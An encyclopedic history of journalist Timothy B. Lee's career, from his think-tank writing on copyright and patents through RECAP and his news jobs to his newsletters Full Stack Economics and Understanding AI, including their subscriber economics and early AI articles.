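# The history of Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI

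## Timothy B. Lee's work in policy research and journalism before 2021

Understanding AI is an email newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and how it is changing the economy and public policy. The journalist Timothy B. Lee launched it in March 2023 and runs it on the newsletter platform Substack. By then he had spent two decades writing about technology policy, first for think tanks and then, after a computer science degree, for news sites. Lee wrote in *About Timothy B. Lee* that he planned to use his degree to explain how generative AI works, his policy background to cover AI law, and his journalism experience to cover the business strategies of companies such as Google and Microsoft.

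### Think tanks, copyright and patents

After graduating from the University of Minnesota, Lee became a staff writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. His *Disclosure Statement* dates that job to 2003–2005. He then moved to the Show-Me Institute in St. Louis, where, according to CircleID's *Timothy B. Lee*, he documented the abuse of eminent domain (the government's power to take private property) in Missouri until 2007. Cato later made him an adjunct scholar. His two main Cato papers date from after he left the staff.

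The earlier paper, *Circumventing Competition*, came out in March 2006 and concerned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This 1998 law made it a crime to get around digital rights management, the software locks that control how people use music, films and e-books. Lee (2006) compared the locks to fences. Trespass law already protects landowners, he argued, so Congress has no need to make fence-hopping a federal crime, let alone outlaw stepladders. A long series of court decisions had given copyright something like trespass law, which Lee thought Congress had discarded.

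His best example was the IBM personal computer. Every IBM machine contained basic software called the BIOS, and no compatible computer could run without one. Companies that simply copied IBM's BIOS lost in court. Phoenix Technologies avoided this by using two teams of engineers. One team studied IBM's BIOS and described everything it did, leaving out IBM's code. The other team, which had never seen the original, wrote a new BIOS from that description. IBM did not sue, and the descendants of those clones still dominated the market when Lee was writing. In 1992 a federal appeals court went further and let the games company Accolade copy some of Sega's software to work out how to make games for Sega's console.

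Plenty of critics had already complained that the DMCA stopped people from using music and films they had paid for. Lee was more interested in the competitors who never got started. In *The DMCA, IBM Clones, and Intra-Platform Competition* (2006), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he argued that competition within a platform usually drives progress more than competition between platforms. Phoenix could sell a BIOS for IBM clones without inventing a whole computer or asking IBM. Under the DMCA, a company that wanted to do the same to Apple's iTunes would have to break Apple's lock first, which is a crime. When the Cato Institute announced Lee's study, it named Apple, RealNetworks and TiVo as beneficiaries of the law, and hobbyists and small startups as its likeliest victims. Lee wanted Congress to repeal the ban on breaking such locks and leave the matter to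 judges.

That remedy depends on judges ruling correctly, and one of Lee's own examples complicates his case for it. In 2000, MP3.com lost in a federal district court over a service that let people stream CDs they already owned. Lee took the ruling as evidence that copyright holders were doing well enough without the DMCA, but it is also evidence that courts protected new technology less reliably than he wanted.

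Lee had a similar worry that big companies would use software patents to shut out small ones. In March 2007 he wrote an article for the technology news site Ars Technica about a 1991 memo by Bill Gates, and he used the memo against Microsoft in a New York Times op-ed on June 9. Gates had told his executives that the industry would be at a standstill if people had patented its basic ideas early on. He feared that "some large company will patent some obvious thing" and take as much of Microsoft's profits as it wanted. By 2007 Microsoft's general counsel was calling patents essential to breakthroughs in software. In *Bill Gates's Flip-Flop*, published by the Cato Institute, Lee wrote that the change was unsurprising because Microsoft was now the entrenched incumbent.

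The op-ed used Vonage, an internet telephone company with more than two million customers, as a current example. Verizon, a competitor, had sued Vonage for patent infringement and won a verdict that March. Two of Verizon's patents covered the idea of translating phone numbers into internet addresses. In Technology Liberation Front's *Some Obvious Thing* (2007), Lee said it was virtually impossible to build a consumer-friendly internet phone without that translation, so a Verizon win on appeal would probably put Vonage out of business.

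### Princeton, network neutrality and RECAP

In 2008 Lee began graduate study in computer science at Princeton under Ed Felten, who ran the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). That November Cato published Lee's paper *The Durable Internet*, about network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic alike, regardless of content or sender. Lee liked the principle but argued that it could survive without legal protection, because owning the cables gives a company little practical control over how people use them.

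He set out the reasoning in *How Fragile Is the Internet?* (2008), a post on CITP's blog, Freedom to Tinker. Supporters of regulation feared deep packet inspection, a technology that lets a provider look inside the data it carries. Lee replied that engineers would have to describe each type of traffic they wanted to block, that the work would grow as the internet did, and that mistakes would also block innocent traffic. He put more weight on economics. AOL and CompuServe had tried to manage everything on their networks and had bogged down while still tiny by the internet's later standards. Lee argued that if a provider broke a large share of websites, customers would leave or downgrade to cheaper service, even where the provider faced little competition. Comcast had interfered with the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent the year before, and Lee thought the angry response would discourage others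 from going further.

He also expected a law to backfire through what economists call regulatory capture. Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from the railroads, but Lee argued that it ended up shielding them from competition. He saw the same pattern in the regulation of airlines and telephones.

Readers of the post quickly found a weakness in Lee's economic argument. One of them, in Manhattan, had a choice of two providers. His own, Time Warner, sold a phone service that competed with the Vonage phone he used. He pointed out that Time Warner could make Vonage calls a little worse and the customer would never know why. Another reader doubted that a provider could do this often enough to make real money and still keep it secret. But Lee's argument depends on customers noticing what their provider is doing, so it works well against wholesale blocking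 and much less well against a slight, deniable slowdown.

*Tim Lee's Twin Fallacies* (2008), a post on the blog Managing Miracles, was blunter. The blogger, who had been arguing with Lee by email about a draft since March, accused him of treating any one regulation as if it were as bad as all regulation combined. The blog appears to have belonged to Stephen Schultze, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center, who built a piece of software with Lee within a year of the post.

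The software, called RECAP, targeted PACER, the online system through which the US federal courts distribute their records. Copyright does not cover federal court proceedings, but PACER still charged for them, at eight cents a page in 2009, and counted search results as pages. Technology Liberation Front (2009) complained that a search that found nothing cost eight cents and one that found a lot could cost $2.40.

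RECAP (PACER spelled backwards) was an add-on for the Firefox web browser. Its users still paid for documents on PACER, but whenever they bought one, the add-on automatically sent a copy to a public collection hosted by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, as CITP's *RECAP* (2009) explained. RECAP then told later users that a free copy existed, which saved them money, the Berkman Center noted. The weakness of the design is that RECAP has no free copy of a document until one of its users buys it.

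RECAP launched in August 2009. Free Law Project's *Our RECAP Partnership with Princeton University's CITP* (2014) credits it to Schultze, Harlan Yu, Lee and Felten. Lee, a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, began his Freedom to Tinker post *The Trouble with PACER Fees* by quoting a reader who found eight cents a page "hardly burdensome" and saw a "socialistic cultural trend" behind RECAP.

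Lee received his master's degree in 2010. A grant from Public.Resource.Org, Carl Malamud's nonprofit for government transparency, supported his work at Princeton for the following school year.

### Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox

Lee wrote regularly for Ars Technica as a student and began working there full-time after graduate school. In May 2013 he left for Wonkblog, the Washington Post's policy blog, which Ezra Klein led. Lee (2013), in *New Job*, said the move required him to end his relationship with Cato after almost a decade and to sell his Bitcoins.

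He was to learn how Wonkblog worked and then start something similar for technology. The Post launched The Switch on July 29, 2013. Roush (2013), in *Washington Post to start new tech blog*, listed National Security Agency surveillance, patent trolls (firms that make money by suing over patents) and broadband among the blog's subjects, with Lee as anchor and Andrea Peterson and Brian Fung as the other regular writers.

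In an interview for CJR's *WaPo makes a Switch* (2013), Lee said technology sites lacked depth on policy, while Washington's policy reporters did not understand technology as well as those sites did. He wanted to write for both audiences. Post readers knew less about computers than Ars readers, so he would have to explain more, but he thought the Post had more readers. He gave the Stop Online Piracy Act as an example of what reporters miss without a technical background. The bill proposed filtering the domain name system, the internet's address book, and Lee said any programmer would have called the idea "obviously ridiculous."

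Lee also defended reporters who let their opinions show. Print newspapers kept news and opinion strictly apart, and he said Wonkblog's style made people on the print side of the Post nervous, but that reporters on a crowded web needed to show some opinion. A few years earlier, he had written that the Post was almost certainly incapable of supporting good bloggers, and he credited Klein with changing that.

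Lee's articles ranged from *Here are eight ways investing in Bitcoins could go horribly wrong*, a warning to would-be investors, to *Blind advocates: Hollywood lobbying threatens deal for accessible books*, which returned to copyright and the people it excludes. Technology Liberation Front's *Timothy B. Lee* (2013) lists both alongside an interview with Lee whose topics included whether paywalls were here to stay.

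Lee's job at the Post lasted less than a year. Klein left to start a news site at Vox Media and took several colleagues with him, and *Tech writer Lee leaving Washington Post* (Roush, 2014) reported in February that Lee would follow. In *New job*, Lee (2014) described the new site, Vox, as "focused on explanatory journalism" and said he expected to cover the same technology policy topics there. He later became a senior editor, the title given in his Libertarianism.org profile, *Timothy B. Lee*.

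At Vox, Lee kept writing about subjects he had covered before. In May 2014 he wrote an article about the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals. One reader who hated it understood its complaint to be that the court and the patent bar were too cozy, and called this a "nitpick." Another article covered Comcast and the payments that networks make to one another for carrying traffic. A Comcast customer in Seattle disputed some of the details but accepted what he took to be the main point, that Netflix was sending Comcast a great deal of traffic and Comcast could hold out for more money because it owned the last stretch of cable to the home. If he read Lee correctly, that argument is much closer to the worries of Lee's critics in 2008 than to *The Durable Internet*.

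In 2017 Lee returned to Ars Technica for what he counts, in *About Me*, as the third time. His article from this period that matters most for Understanding AI is *How computers got shockingly good at recognizing images*, published in December 2018. It explained one of the technologies whose rapid progress in the 2010s had surprised him. Shortly before he started Understanding AI, Lee told subscribers to his earlier newsletter, Full Stack Economics, that he wanted to write "a piece like this" about *Attention Is All You Need*. That 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

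### How a subscription newsletter earns money

Lee left Ars in 2021 to write newsletters full-time. On the page for Full Stack Economics, he said his goal was to be "100 percent reader-supported." Most readers on the email list of a newsletter like his pay nothing. The share who pay is called the conversion rate. Paying subscribers pay a monthly or annual fee for access to paywalled posts or parts of posts, and Substack takes 10 percent. For example, a newsletter with 10,000 readers, a conversion rate of 5 percent and a price of $100 a year has 500 paying subscribers, who bring in $50,000. Substack keeps $5,000, which leaves the writer $45,000 before card-processing charges and taxes. The writer can earn more by raising the price, finding more readers or converting more of them, but efforts to do one can hinder another. A stricter paywall gives readers a better reason to pay but leaves fewer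 free articles for them to share with people who haven't heard of the newsletter.

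## Full Stack Economics, Lee's first newsletter, 2021 to early 2023

Lee launched Full Stack Economics in August 2021 with his friend Alan Cole, an economist. Lee wrote in *Six economics-related newsletters you should read in 2022* (2021) that it had started with 750 readers from a previous newsletter, so it wasn't strictly his first.

Cole's background was in tax policy. The Conference Board's *Alan Cole* lists earlier jobs at the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, and at Congress's Joint Economic Committee, where he was a senior economist under Senator Mike Lee. He had an MBA from the Wharton School. The plan was for Timothy Lee to write about new technology and changes in business, while Cole covered the wider economy and economic policymaking in Washington.

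The name came from software, which programmers build in layers that each rely on the ones below. On Lee's laptop, for example, the Chrome browser ran on top of Apple's operating system, and Ghost, the software he and Cole used to publish the newsletter, ran on top of Chrome. A "full-stack" developer can work on several layers at once, which helps when a problem comes from how the layers interact.

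Lee thought economic problems often worked the same way. His first example in *What is full-stack economics?* was the cost of transit projects such as New York's Second Avenue Subway. An engineer explaining that cost would start with the pipes and cables already under Manhattan. Digging stations from below, without opening the street, is often very expensive or impossible. The alternative is to move the pipes and cables, but they belong to different agencies, some of which don't much care whether the subway gets built. Bargaining adds to the cost too, because once a city has spent heavily on a project, everyone whose cooperation it still needs can hold out for more money or other concessions. Lee argued that a specialist in any one of these subjects would probably overrate its importance and miss how it affected the others.

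Lee's first article was about an Amazon grocery store in Washington with no checkout lines. Cole wrote about nine fast-growing western cities that were taking in people priced out of California. Planetizen's *The 'Mountain Lion' Cities Rising in the U.S. West* (2021) relayed his argument to readers interested in urban planning.

### The plan and the result

Full Stack Economics grew quickly at first. After a month and 15 posts, Lee reported in *How are we doing?* that it had just passed 2,400 readers. It had more than 4,000 at the end of 2021, although Cole had spent much of the previous six weeks on paternity leave. After nine months it had 6,800. Growth then slowed, partly because Lee and Cole stopped publishing in July 2022, and the total that August was 7,500.

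Everything was free at first. Even after Lee and Cole started asking for money, they kept almost all their articles free, so paying subscribers were mostly supporting work that anyone could read. In *This week only, annual subscriptions are 20 percent off*, they announced short posts for paying subscribers only, including quick takes on the news, summaries of new research and answers to subscribers' questions. Paying subscribers also got the articles as a podcast, read by text-to-speech software. At the same time, Lee and Cole raised the annual price to $99 and gave existing readers a week to sign up for $79.

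Lee had hoped Full Stack Economics would reach 10,000 readers in its first year and expected around 10 percent of them to pay. He thought 1,000 paying subscribers would put the business on track to be sustainable. In August 2022, he reported that only about 5 percent of its 7,500 readers had paid, which works out to roughly 375 people.

At $99 a year, 1,000 paying subscribers would bring in $99,000, and 375 would bring in $37,125. The second sum is about 37 percent of the first, which fits Lee's statement that he and Cole earned less than half of what they had expected. An even split of $37,125 would have given each of them about $18,500 for the year, before card fees and hosting costs, compared with $49,500 under the original plan. Their actual income was probably lower, because many people had signed up only after big discounts and some had presumably paid the older, lower price.

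Lee considered the conversion rate a bigger problem than the number of readers, and the arithmetic supports him. With 10,000 readers and 5 percent paying, the newsletter would have had 500 paying subscribers, compared with 750 if 10 percent of its actual 7,500 readers had paid. Still, 5 percent was within the 5 to 10 percent range that Substack gave as typical. Lee and Cole had planned on 10 percent because they believed an economics newsletter would sell well.

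### Cole's departure

Cole left in July 2022 for a full-time job in the public policy arm of The Conference Board, a business research organization. In *On the future of Full Stack Economics*, he told readers that the offer made sense financially and would let him write in depth about subjects he enjoyed without worrying about "whether there's a paying mass market for them." He planned to keep sending his work for free to anyone who wanted it. He has since returned to the Tax Foundation as a senior economist.

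Lee and Cole didn't feel comfortable charging people who had signed up for regular writing from both of them. They stopped the monthly payments, and within hours of Cole's announcement Lee began refunding annual subscribers for the unused part of their year. The refunds were expensive for a newsletter that already earned too little, and Lee would have to win back every paying subscriber later. He explained to subscribers in *Can we chat?* that he also expected to change the newsletter's format and subjects, and wanted a clear plan before he asked for money again. To help him make one, he offered readers 24 half-hour video calls over the next three days.

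The next day he tested positive for COVID. His symptoms were mild, but the illness and then summer travel held up the new plan until August. He could afford the delay because his wife, a physician, earned enough to support the family and had agreed that he could keep writing the newsletter despite its modest revenue. He also made some money selling articles to sites such as Slate and Ars Technica.

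### A lower price and a new platform

Lee already had some evidence about price. In September 2021 he and Cole had surveyed their readers, and 35 percent of respondents said they would pay $8 a month, while only 7 percent said they would pay $12. For every 100 respondents, the lower price would bring in $280 a month and the higher one $84.

Lee warned that the respondents weren't a representative sample. The newsletter later charged $9.50 a month, or $99 a year, which is $8.25 a month. About 5 percent of readers paid, far below the 35 percent in the survey. People who fill in a survey are likely to be unusually keen, and saying you would pay doesn't commit you to paying. The survey is better evidence that price mattered to readers than of how many would buy at any given price.

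When the newsletter came back on September 20, 2022, Lee charged $7 a month or $66 a year. Until October 14, new subscribers could get a year for $49.50, half the old rate. He told Full Stack Economics readers that they should pay less because one writer would publish less than two had, and he planned to take every August off. He had also suggested that a price cut might more than pay for itself. Just to match the revenue from 375 subscribers at $99, he needed 50 percent more subscribers at $66, or about 560, which was 7.5 percent of his readers. He no longer had to split the money with anyone, though.

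He moved from Ghost to Substack at the same time. Ghost had worked well enough, and unlike Substack it didn't take a share of revenue. But Lee had to find other companies' software for comments and analytics and keep it all running, which was inexpensive but took a fair amount of time, and he had three small children. Substack had comments built in, and it gave him a project manager and an engineer to help move his articles and his list of readers.

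Lee was most interested in Substack's recommendations feature. When people sign up for one Substack newsletter, the site suggests others that its author has picked. Lee had no results of his own yet, but more and more Substack authors he knew were saying that the feature brought them a lot of new readers. He thought that either the saved time or the extra readers could easily be worth 10 percent of his revenue. To cover Substack's cut through recommendations alone, he would need about 11 percent more paying subscribers than he would have had on Ghost, or around 40 more for a newsletter with 375. Card fees hardly affected the comparison, because Lee had also used the payment company Stripe on Ghost. Fortune (2021) put Stripe's charge at about 3 percent.

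### Non-partisan writing and the posts that did well

Over the summer several people had told Lee that the newsletter needed to stand for something. Accurate news and good analysis weren't enough, they said, because people wanted to feel their money was supporting a worthy cause. Lee thought they were "absolutely right" as a practical matter. He believed many of the most successful writers on Substack pandered to partisan audiences, and he expected his own newsletter to grow faster if he took a side.

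He refused because he thought that kind of writing did harm. Journalists make their names by exposing, and often exaggerating, the flaws of important institutions. Lee saw some value in this, but he thought so many people were now doing it, some dishonestly or incompetently, that it was destroying public confidence in institutions society needs. He believed it also deepened partisan divides in a country whose political system depends on compromise. He wanted to defend institutions against unfair attacks, report good news where the evidence supported it, and help readers on the left and right understand each other's ideas about economic policy.

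Lee still showed his opinions, something he had defended reporters for doing when he was at the Washington Post. One of his two most successful articles, *24 charts that show we're (mostly) living better than our parents*, opened with Tucker Carlson on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left both saying that ordinary Americans were getting poorer, then argued that both were wrong. For one chart, Lee went through all 1,566 pages of a 1980 Sears catalog to compare prices with wages. A hammer cost $9.59 in 1980, about 1.4 hours of a typical worker's pay, while a similar one in 2022 cost about half an hour's pay. He also included figures that hurt his case, such as the price of four-year colleges, which had almost tripled after inflation.

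The month Cole left, The Christian Science Monitor's *Why today's Americans live better than their parents* (2022) recommended the article as a "persuasive rebuke to pessimism." So the newsletter could attract attention well beyond its own readers, but it didn't make enough money to keep two writers.

The other big success was "18 charts that explain the American economy," from January 2022. One chart helped explain why home prices had risen so fast. After inflation, the median home cost 52 percent more in 2021 than in 2001, but mortgage rates had fallen so far that the monthly payment was slightly lower. Lee suspected that people shared both articles mainly because they found the data interesting, and he published "14 charts that explain America's inflation mess" on the day he returned.

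He also promised more first-hand reporting, because readers had told him they loved his visits to Amazon's checkout-free stores. For *I visited the first Whole Foods that lets you skip the checkout line*, he bought 39 items and found one mistake on the receipt, where the system had mixed up his ginger with the basil next to it. He went back with his wife and three children to see whether a family passing groceries around would cause errors, but the system got all 20 items right.

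That fall, Lee ordered food from delivery robots at Howard University and George Mason University for *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results*. At Howard, he followed a lost robot around until a woman on a scooter picked it up and carried it across the street to collect his muffin. A different company's robot brought him a donut at George Mason in about 10 minutes.

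For *I drove for Lyft for a week*, published in December, Lee gave 100 rides in 46 hours and earned $1,111, or about $24 an hour before gas and wear on his car. Lyft reported that his passengers had paid $2,139.73, of which he received 52 percent. Lyft kept the other 48 percent and was still losing money, although one economist estimated that traditional taxi dispatchers had operated on about 15 percent of fares. The article got 124 likes on Full Stack Economics, compared with 42 for the inflation charts and 143 for a personal essay about leaning out of his career to support his wife's.

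### The pause

By the start of 2023 Lee was thinking mostly about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion that produces text or pictures on request. He expected it to have large and unpredictable effects on the economy. On February 1 he told Full Stack Economics readers that he wanted to spend the next few months reporting on the technology, the companies behind it and its consequences for policy. He wrote that some of them would find this interesting, but it wasn't what they had signed up for. He would publish the work in a separate "pop-up" newsletter, which would also help him gauge demand for writing about AI.

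So Lee stopped charging for the second time in seven months, using Substack's feature for pausing paid subscriptions. Monthly subscribers would pay nothing during the pause, and annual subscribers would have the missing months added to their subscriptions, or a refund if they preferred. Several readers thought he was being too careful. One called the pause "totally unnecessary" and told him to keep charging and emailing the same list. Another reader admired him for it and said he would pay for Lee's writing on AI as readily as for economics.

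The new prices had been in effect for just over four months, so no annual subscriber on Substack had yet come up for renewal. Lee expected to return to Full Stack Economics later in the spring, with story ideas from his AI reporting, and to restart paid subscriptions then. He published two more economics articles there in the next eight days, but after that the newsletter ran only occasional posts.

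## The launch of Understanding AI and its first paying subscribers, 2023 to 2024

Lee first tried ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released it. In Understanding AI's launch post, *Let's learn about AI together*, published in March 2023, he wrote that it had surprised him more than self-driving cars had fifteen years earlier, or image recognition and voice assistants had in the 2010s. In the four months since ChatGPT's release, critics had pointed out that it was bad at math and logic, had trouble distinguishing truth from falsehood, and had a limited memory. Lee didn't dispute this, but he was more struck by how far the technology had come in three to five years. Image generators had also improved dramatically, and Google's DeepMind had recently used the attention mechanism, a central part of language models, to predict the shapes of proteins.

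Lee kept Understanding AI separate from Full Stack Economics, which he had paused in February, partly because a newsletter with AI in its name would give him a clearer signal of demand. He also explained in the comments on Full Stack Economics that he was planning technical articles that clearly didn't belong in an economics newsletter, and that he didn't want readers to get annoyed and unsubscribe.

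On April 24, he explained the test to his existing subscribers in the Full Stack Economics post *I started a newsletter about AI*. If Understanding AI proved popular, he would continue it indefinitely and refund annual subscribers of Full Stack Economics for the unused part of their subscriptions. If it didn't, he would return to economics full-time in a couple of months. Lee never said how many readers would count as popular. Early growth was also an imperfect measure of popularity, because he was asking Full Stack Economics readers to sign up, so some of the growth would reflect his existing following.

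Lee planned to write about one article a week and did not intend to help readers "keep up" with every development. He listed five kinds of article: technical explainers, law and policy, the labor market and wider economy, the business strategies of large companies and startups, and philosophical questions such as whether language models understand language the way people do. He hoped each kind would improve the others. For example, writing explainers would sharpen his thinking about policy and philosophy, and reporting on startups and workers would help him see which models were useful.

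### Copyright, a cloned voice and jobs

Understanding AI's first full article, *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*, was about Stable Diffusion, software that turns a written request into a picture. Three artists had sued its maker, Stability AI, in January. The photo agency Getty Images also sued the company in February, accusing it of copying more than 12 million photographs.

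The artists called Stable Diffusion a "complex collage tool" that contained compressed copies of its training images. A computer scientist told Lee that this couldn't be right because the software was only a few gigabytes, far too small to hold them. Lee explained that Stable Diffusion learns general features, such as what dogs and beaches look like, by trying to reproduce its training images and adjusting slightly after each attempt. This matters legally because copyright protects a particular painting of a dog but not the fact that dogs have four legs. Courts had already let Google scan library books for a search engine, partly because Google wasn't offering a substitute for the books.

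But Stable Diffusion did sometimes copy. Researchers tried to extract 350,000 of its training images and succeeded with 109, or 0.03 percent. Lee thought even rare copies could weaken Stability AI's defense, and that judges might dislike software that could imitate a living artist and compete with the artist's own work. He thought the plaintiffs had a real chance of winning. He worried that a win for them could limit competition, much as he had worried about digital locks in his 2006 paper. Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion for around $600,000, but if developers needed licenses from thousands or millions of copyright holders, perhaps only a handful of big companies could afford to compete.

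Ars Technica republished the article on April 3 under the headline *Stable Diffusion copyright lawsuits could be a legal earthquake for AI*. The same day, Willison (2023) recommended it on a widely read programming blog for its "subtle points" about fair use.

For Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI*, Lee gave a startup called Play.ht a 30-minute recording of himself and got back, for free, software that could read any text in his voice. A rival company had told him that a project usually took several weeks and cost between four and six figures. He then recorded 12 paragraphs, seven in his real voice and five in the cloned one, and asked people to tell them apart. Most of his family did much better than people who didn't know him well. The latter got 54 percent, barely better than chance, and one listener who got all 12 wrong said the "AI" sounded like "a mopey person with a cold."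 His wife, sister, brother and mother-in-law got perfect scores, and his father got 10. His mother, who the headline said couldn't tell the difference, got five.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, published on April 24, Lee (2023) started from a 2011 essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that software was "eating the world." Lee reviewed the successful internet startups of the following decade and found that most were in fields that were already digital or had made modest improvements to older ones. People still went to largely the same schools and hospitals. He expected AI to be a big deal, perhaps bigger than the internet, but he thought its effects would be concentrated in industries and occupations that deal mainly in information. Most of the American economy delivers physical things and services, such as homes, restaurant meals and haircuts.

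Lee argued that one obstacle to automation was robotics. A plumber has to climb ladders, carry heavy objects and do delicate work with his hands, and even software with a perfect knowledge of plumbing would lack a suitable body. Another obstacle was that customers often want a person to serve them. Starbucks could have automated its coffee shops, he wrote, but in 2012 it had told baristas to stop making several drinks at once because customers complained that the work looked like an assembly line.

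Lee used the history of cash machines to predict how AI would affect office work. Banks installed hundreds of thousands of the machines in the 1980s and 1990s, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of tellers changed little between 1980 and 2010. Lee expected many companies to respond similarly to more productive programmers, by producing more software. He was also skeptical of a new ranking of the occupations most exposed to language models, which put telemarketers first and included judges and psychologists. Ed Felten, Lee's old adviser at Princeton, was one of the researchers behind the ranking. Lee replied that people would want human judges no matter how well a computer could apply the law.

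The argument about physical work is stronger than the one about office work. Cash machines did only part of a teller's job, so we can't learn much from them about software that does nearly all of somebody's job. Lee allowed for some of this, writing that AI might replace a few categories of workers completely and would probably feel like a revolution to people who sat at a computer all day.

The article brought the newsletter some early publicity. The podcast The Realignment gave it a 45-minute episode in May 2023, and Faster, Please! interviewed Lee for *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong* and recommended his new newsletter. Three years later the economist Brad DeLong called the article "a very useful corrective" to panic about AI and jobs.

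### The explainer on large language models

Lee spent about two months researching an article on how language models work and wrote it with Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. Lee and Trott (2023) published it on July 27 as *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. They wrote that many people had heard that these models learn to predict the next word, but that explanations tended to stop there.

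They began with word vectors. A language model represents each word as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Washington is at 38.9 degrees north and 77 degrees west, and New York is at 40.7 and 74, so you can tell from the coordinates that the two cities are close. In the same way, the numbers for "cat" are close to those for "dog" and "kitten." You can also do arithmetic with word vectors. Google researchers took the vector for "biggest," subtracted "big" and added "small," and the closest word to the result was "smallest."

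A single vector for each word isn't enough, because "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The article therefore explained the transformer, which adjusts each word's vector to fit the words around it. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model Lee and Trott used as their main example, does this in 96 layers of two steps each. The attention step moves information between words. In "John wants his bank to cash the," it can match "his" with "John" and copy information about John into the vector for "his." The feed-forward step then works on each word separately and adds information the model learned in training. By the last layer, the vector for the final word should contain everything needed to predict the next word.

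One of their examples came from researchers at Brown University, who had studied a 24-layer version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They gave it a question and answer about the capital of France, then asked for the capital of Poland and checked its best guess after every layer. For the first 15 layers, the guess was a seemingly random word. From the 16th to the 19th, it was "Poland," which was wrong but related. From the 20th layer on, it was "Warsaw."

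The researchers found that the feed-forward step in the 20th layer added a vector that turns a country into its capital. When they added the same vector to "China," they got "Beijing." When they switched that step off, the model stopped answering "Warsaw." But it could answer again if they put the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start of the prompt, probably because the attention steps copied the name from there. Lee and Trott used this to explain that attention retrieves information from earlier in the prompt, while the feed-forward layers supply facts the model learned in training.

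They were careful not to suggest that such research had fully explained how language models work. A five-person team at Redwood Research needed a 25-page paper to describe how GPT-2 completed a sentence about John giving a drink to Mary. The team identified nine attention heads (the parts of the model that carry out the attention step) that together kept it from repeating John's name. This finding didn't explain why the model predicted a person's name at all.

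To explain training, Lee and Trott asked readers to imagine 50,257 faucets, one for each word, connected by a maze of pipes and valves. Water should come out of only the faucet for the correct next word. When it comes out of the wrong one, an army of squirrels runs back along the pipes and adjusts the valves a little. In a real model, the valves are numbers called parameters, and an algorithm called backpropagation uses calculus to work out how much to change each one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Its training text contained about 500 billion words, roughly 5,000 times as many as a child typically encounters by age 10.

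Lee and Trott ended the article by asking whether any of this amounts to understanding. A Stanford psychologist had found that GPT-4 correctly answered about 95 percent of his questions about other people's beliefs. But small changes to the questions had made GPT-3 do much worse, and Trott suspected that models might be succeeding by some shortcut. Lee and Trott thought reliable performance was worth studying whether or not the models understood language as people do. Several commenters on Understanding AI argued at length about whether a machine that only does math can reason.

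Lee and Trott made the article readable partly by leaving things out. They omitted that models work on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, though both explained this in the comments after a reader asked about commas. A bigger omission was the further training with human feedback that OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT, which they mentioned only in a footnote. The article therefore gives readers a good idea of how a model predicts text, but much less of an idea why ChatGPT behaves like an assistant.

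Ars Technica republished the article within days, with a note at the end inviting people to subscribe to Understanding AI. In *A jargon-free explanation of how AI large language models work*, Greenhalgh (2023) bookmarked that version on July 31 for classes, before reading it. Spanish and Portuguese translations followed, and Lee agreed when a reader asked to publish one in Chinese. That November, he called the article his most popular post so far.

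### Asking readers to pay

Lee began charging subscribers between November 20 and November 28, 2023. Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2023) lists the year's posts in order, with the announcement between *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, which he wrote on the Monday after the firing, and *A lot of jobs aren't in danger from AI*, dated November 28.

A paid subscription to Understanding AI cost $8 a month or $75 a year, slightly more than Lee had charged for Full Stack Economics after its relaunch. In *I just activated paid subscriptions and would love your support*, he thanked 190 people who had already pledged to pay. If all of them had taken annual subscriptions, they would have brought in $14,250, or $12,825 after Substack's 10 percent fee. That was far below a full-time income, and Full Stack Economics had had about twice as many paying subscribers in the summer of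 2022.

He also reserved some posts for paying subscribers, whereas Full Stack Economics had kept almost all its articles free. The November 28 article was one of these posts. Anyone could read the opening, about Lee's first session with a personal trainer, but readers had to subscribe or start a seven-day free trial to read the rest, which explained the connection to AI.

Lee told readers that he had been publishing two to three times a month, instead of weekly as he had planned, because many of his posts took a lot of research. He said he would keep to that pace, but he published seven more posts by the end of December, including two about the turmoil at OpenAI. Six of the 32 posts in 2023 were about self-driving cars, which were not among the five subjects he had planned to cover.

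### Recognition and "1,000 true fans"

In March 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict future events, started a series of questions based on Lee's writing. *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series With Timothy B. Lee* (christian, March 28, 2024) gave three examples: when the public would get GPT-5, how many US states would have Waymo's driverless taxis, and which lab's model would get the highest score in 2025 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One commenter, who had followed Lee since Full Stack Economics, welcomed the "additional rigor." A forecast of the number of states is easier to check than a journalist's general statement that robotaxis are spreading.

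The libertarian magazine Reason reviewed the newsletter the same year in *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi*, praising Lee for covering AI "like a normal newsworthy subject," with original reporting, chatbot comparisons and even-handed articles on law. The reviewer's main takeaway was that AI would be a "normal-ish technology" with "normal-ish impacts on the world."

The review's best evidence was Lee's 2023 article about translators, who were already competing with powerful AI. Translation had become cheaper and companies were buying more of it. Some translators had moved into legal and medical work, where mistakes can have serious consequences, while others used AI to work faster or left the industry. This fits Lee's view that AI would hit information work hardest, but "normal-ish" understates the effect on the translators who left. It also leaves out his expectation that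 AI might matter more than the internet. Lee had occasionally written for Reason, so his work was not entirely new to the magazine.

Two better-known interviewers followed in November. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, talked to Lee about the state of AI, the limits of language models and which company would win in self-driving cars, according to Stratechery's summary (2024). On November 15, Derek Thompson (2024) interviewed Lee only about self-driving cars, a subject missing from Lee's original plan, in *The self driving revolution is real and it could be spectacular*, an episode of the podcast Plain English. Derek Thompson doubted that the news media, himself included, had conveyed how large the technology's effects could be.

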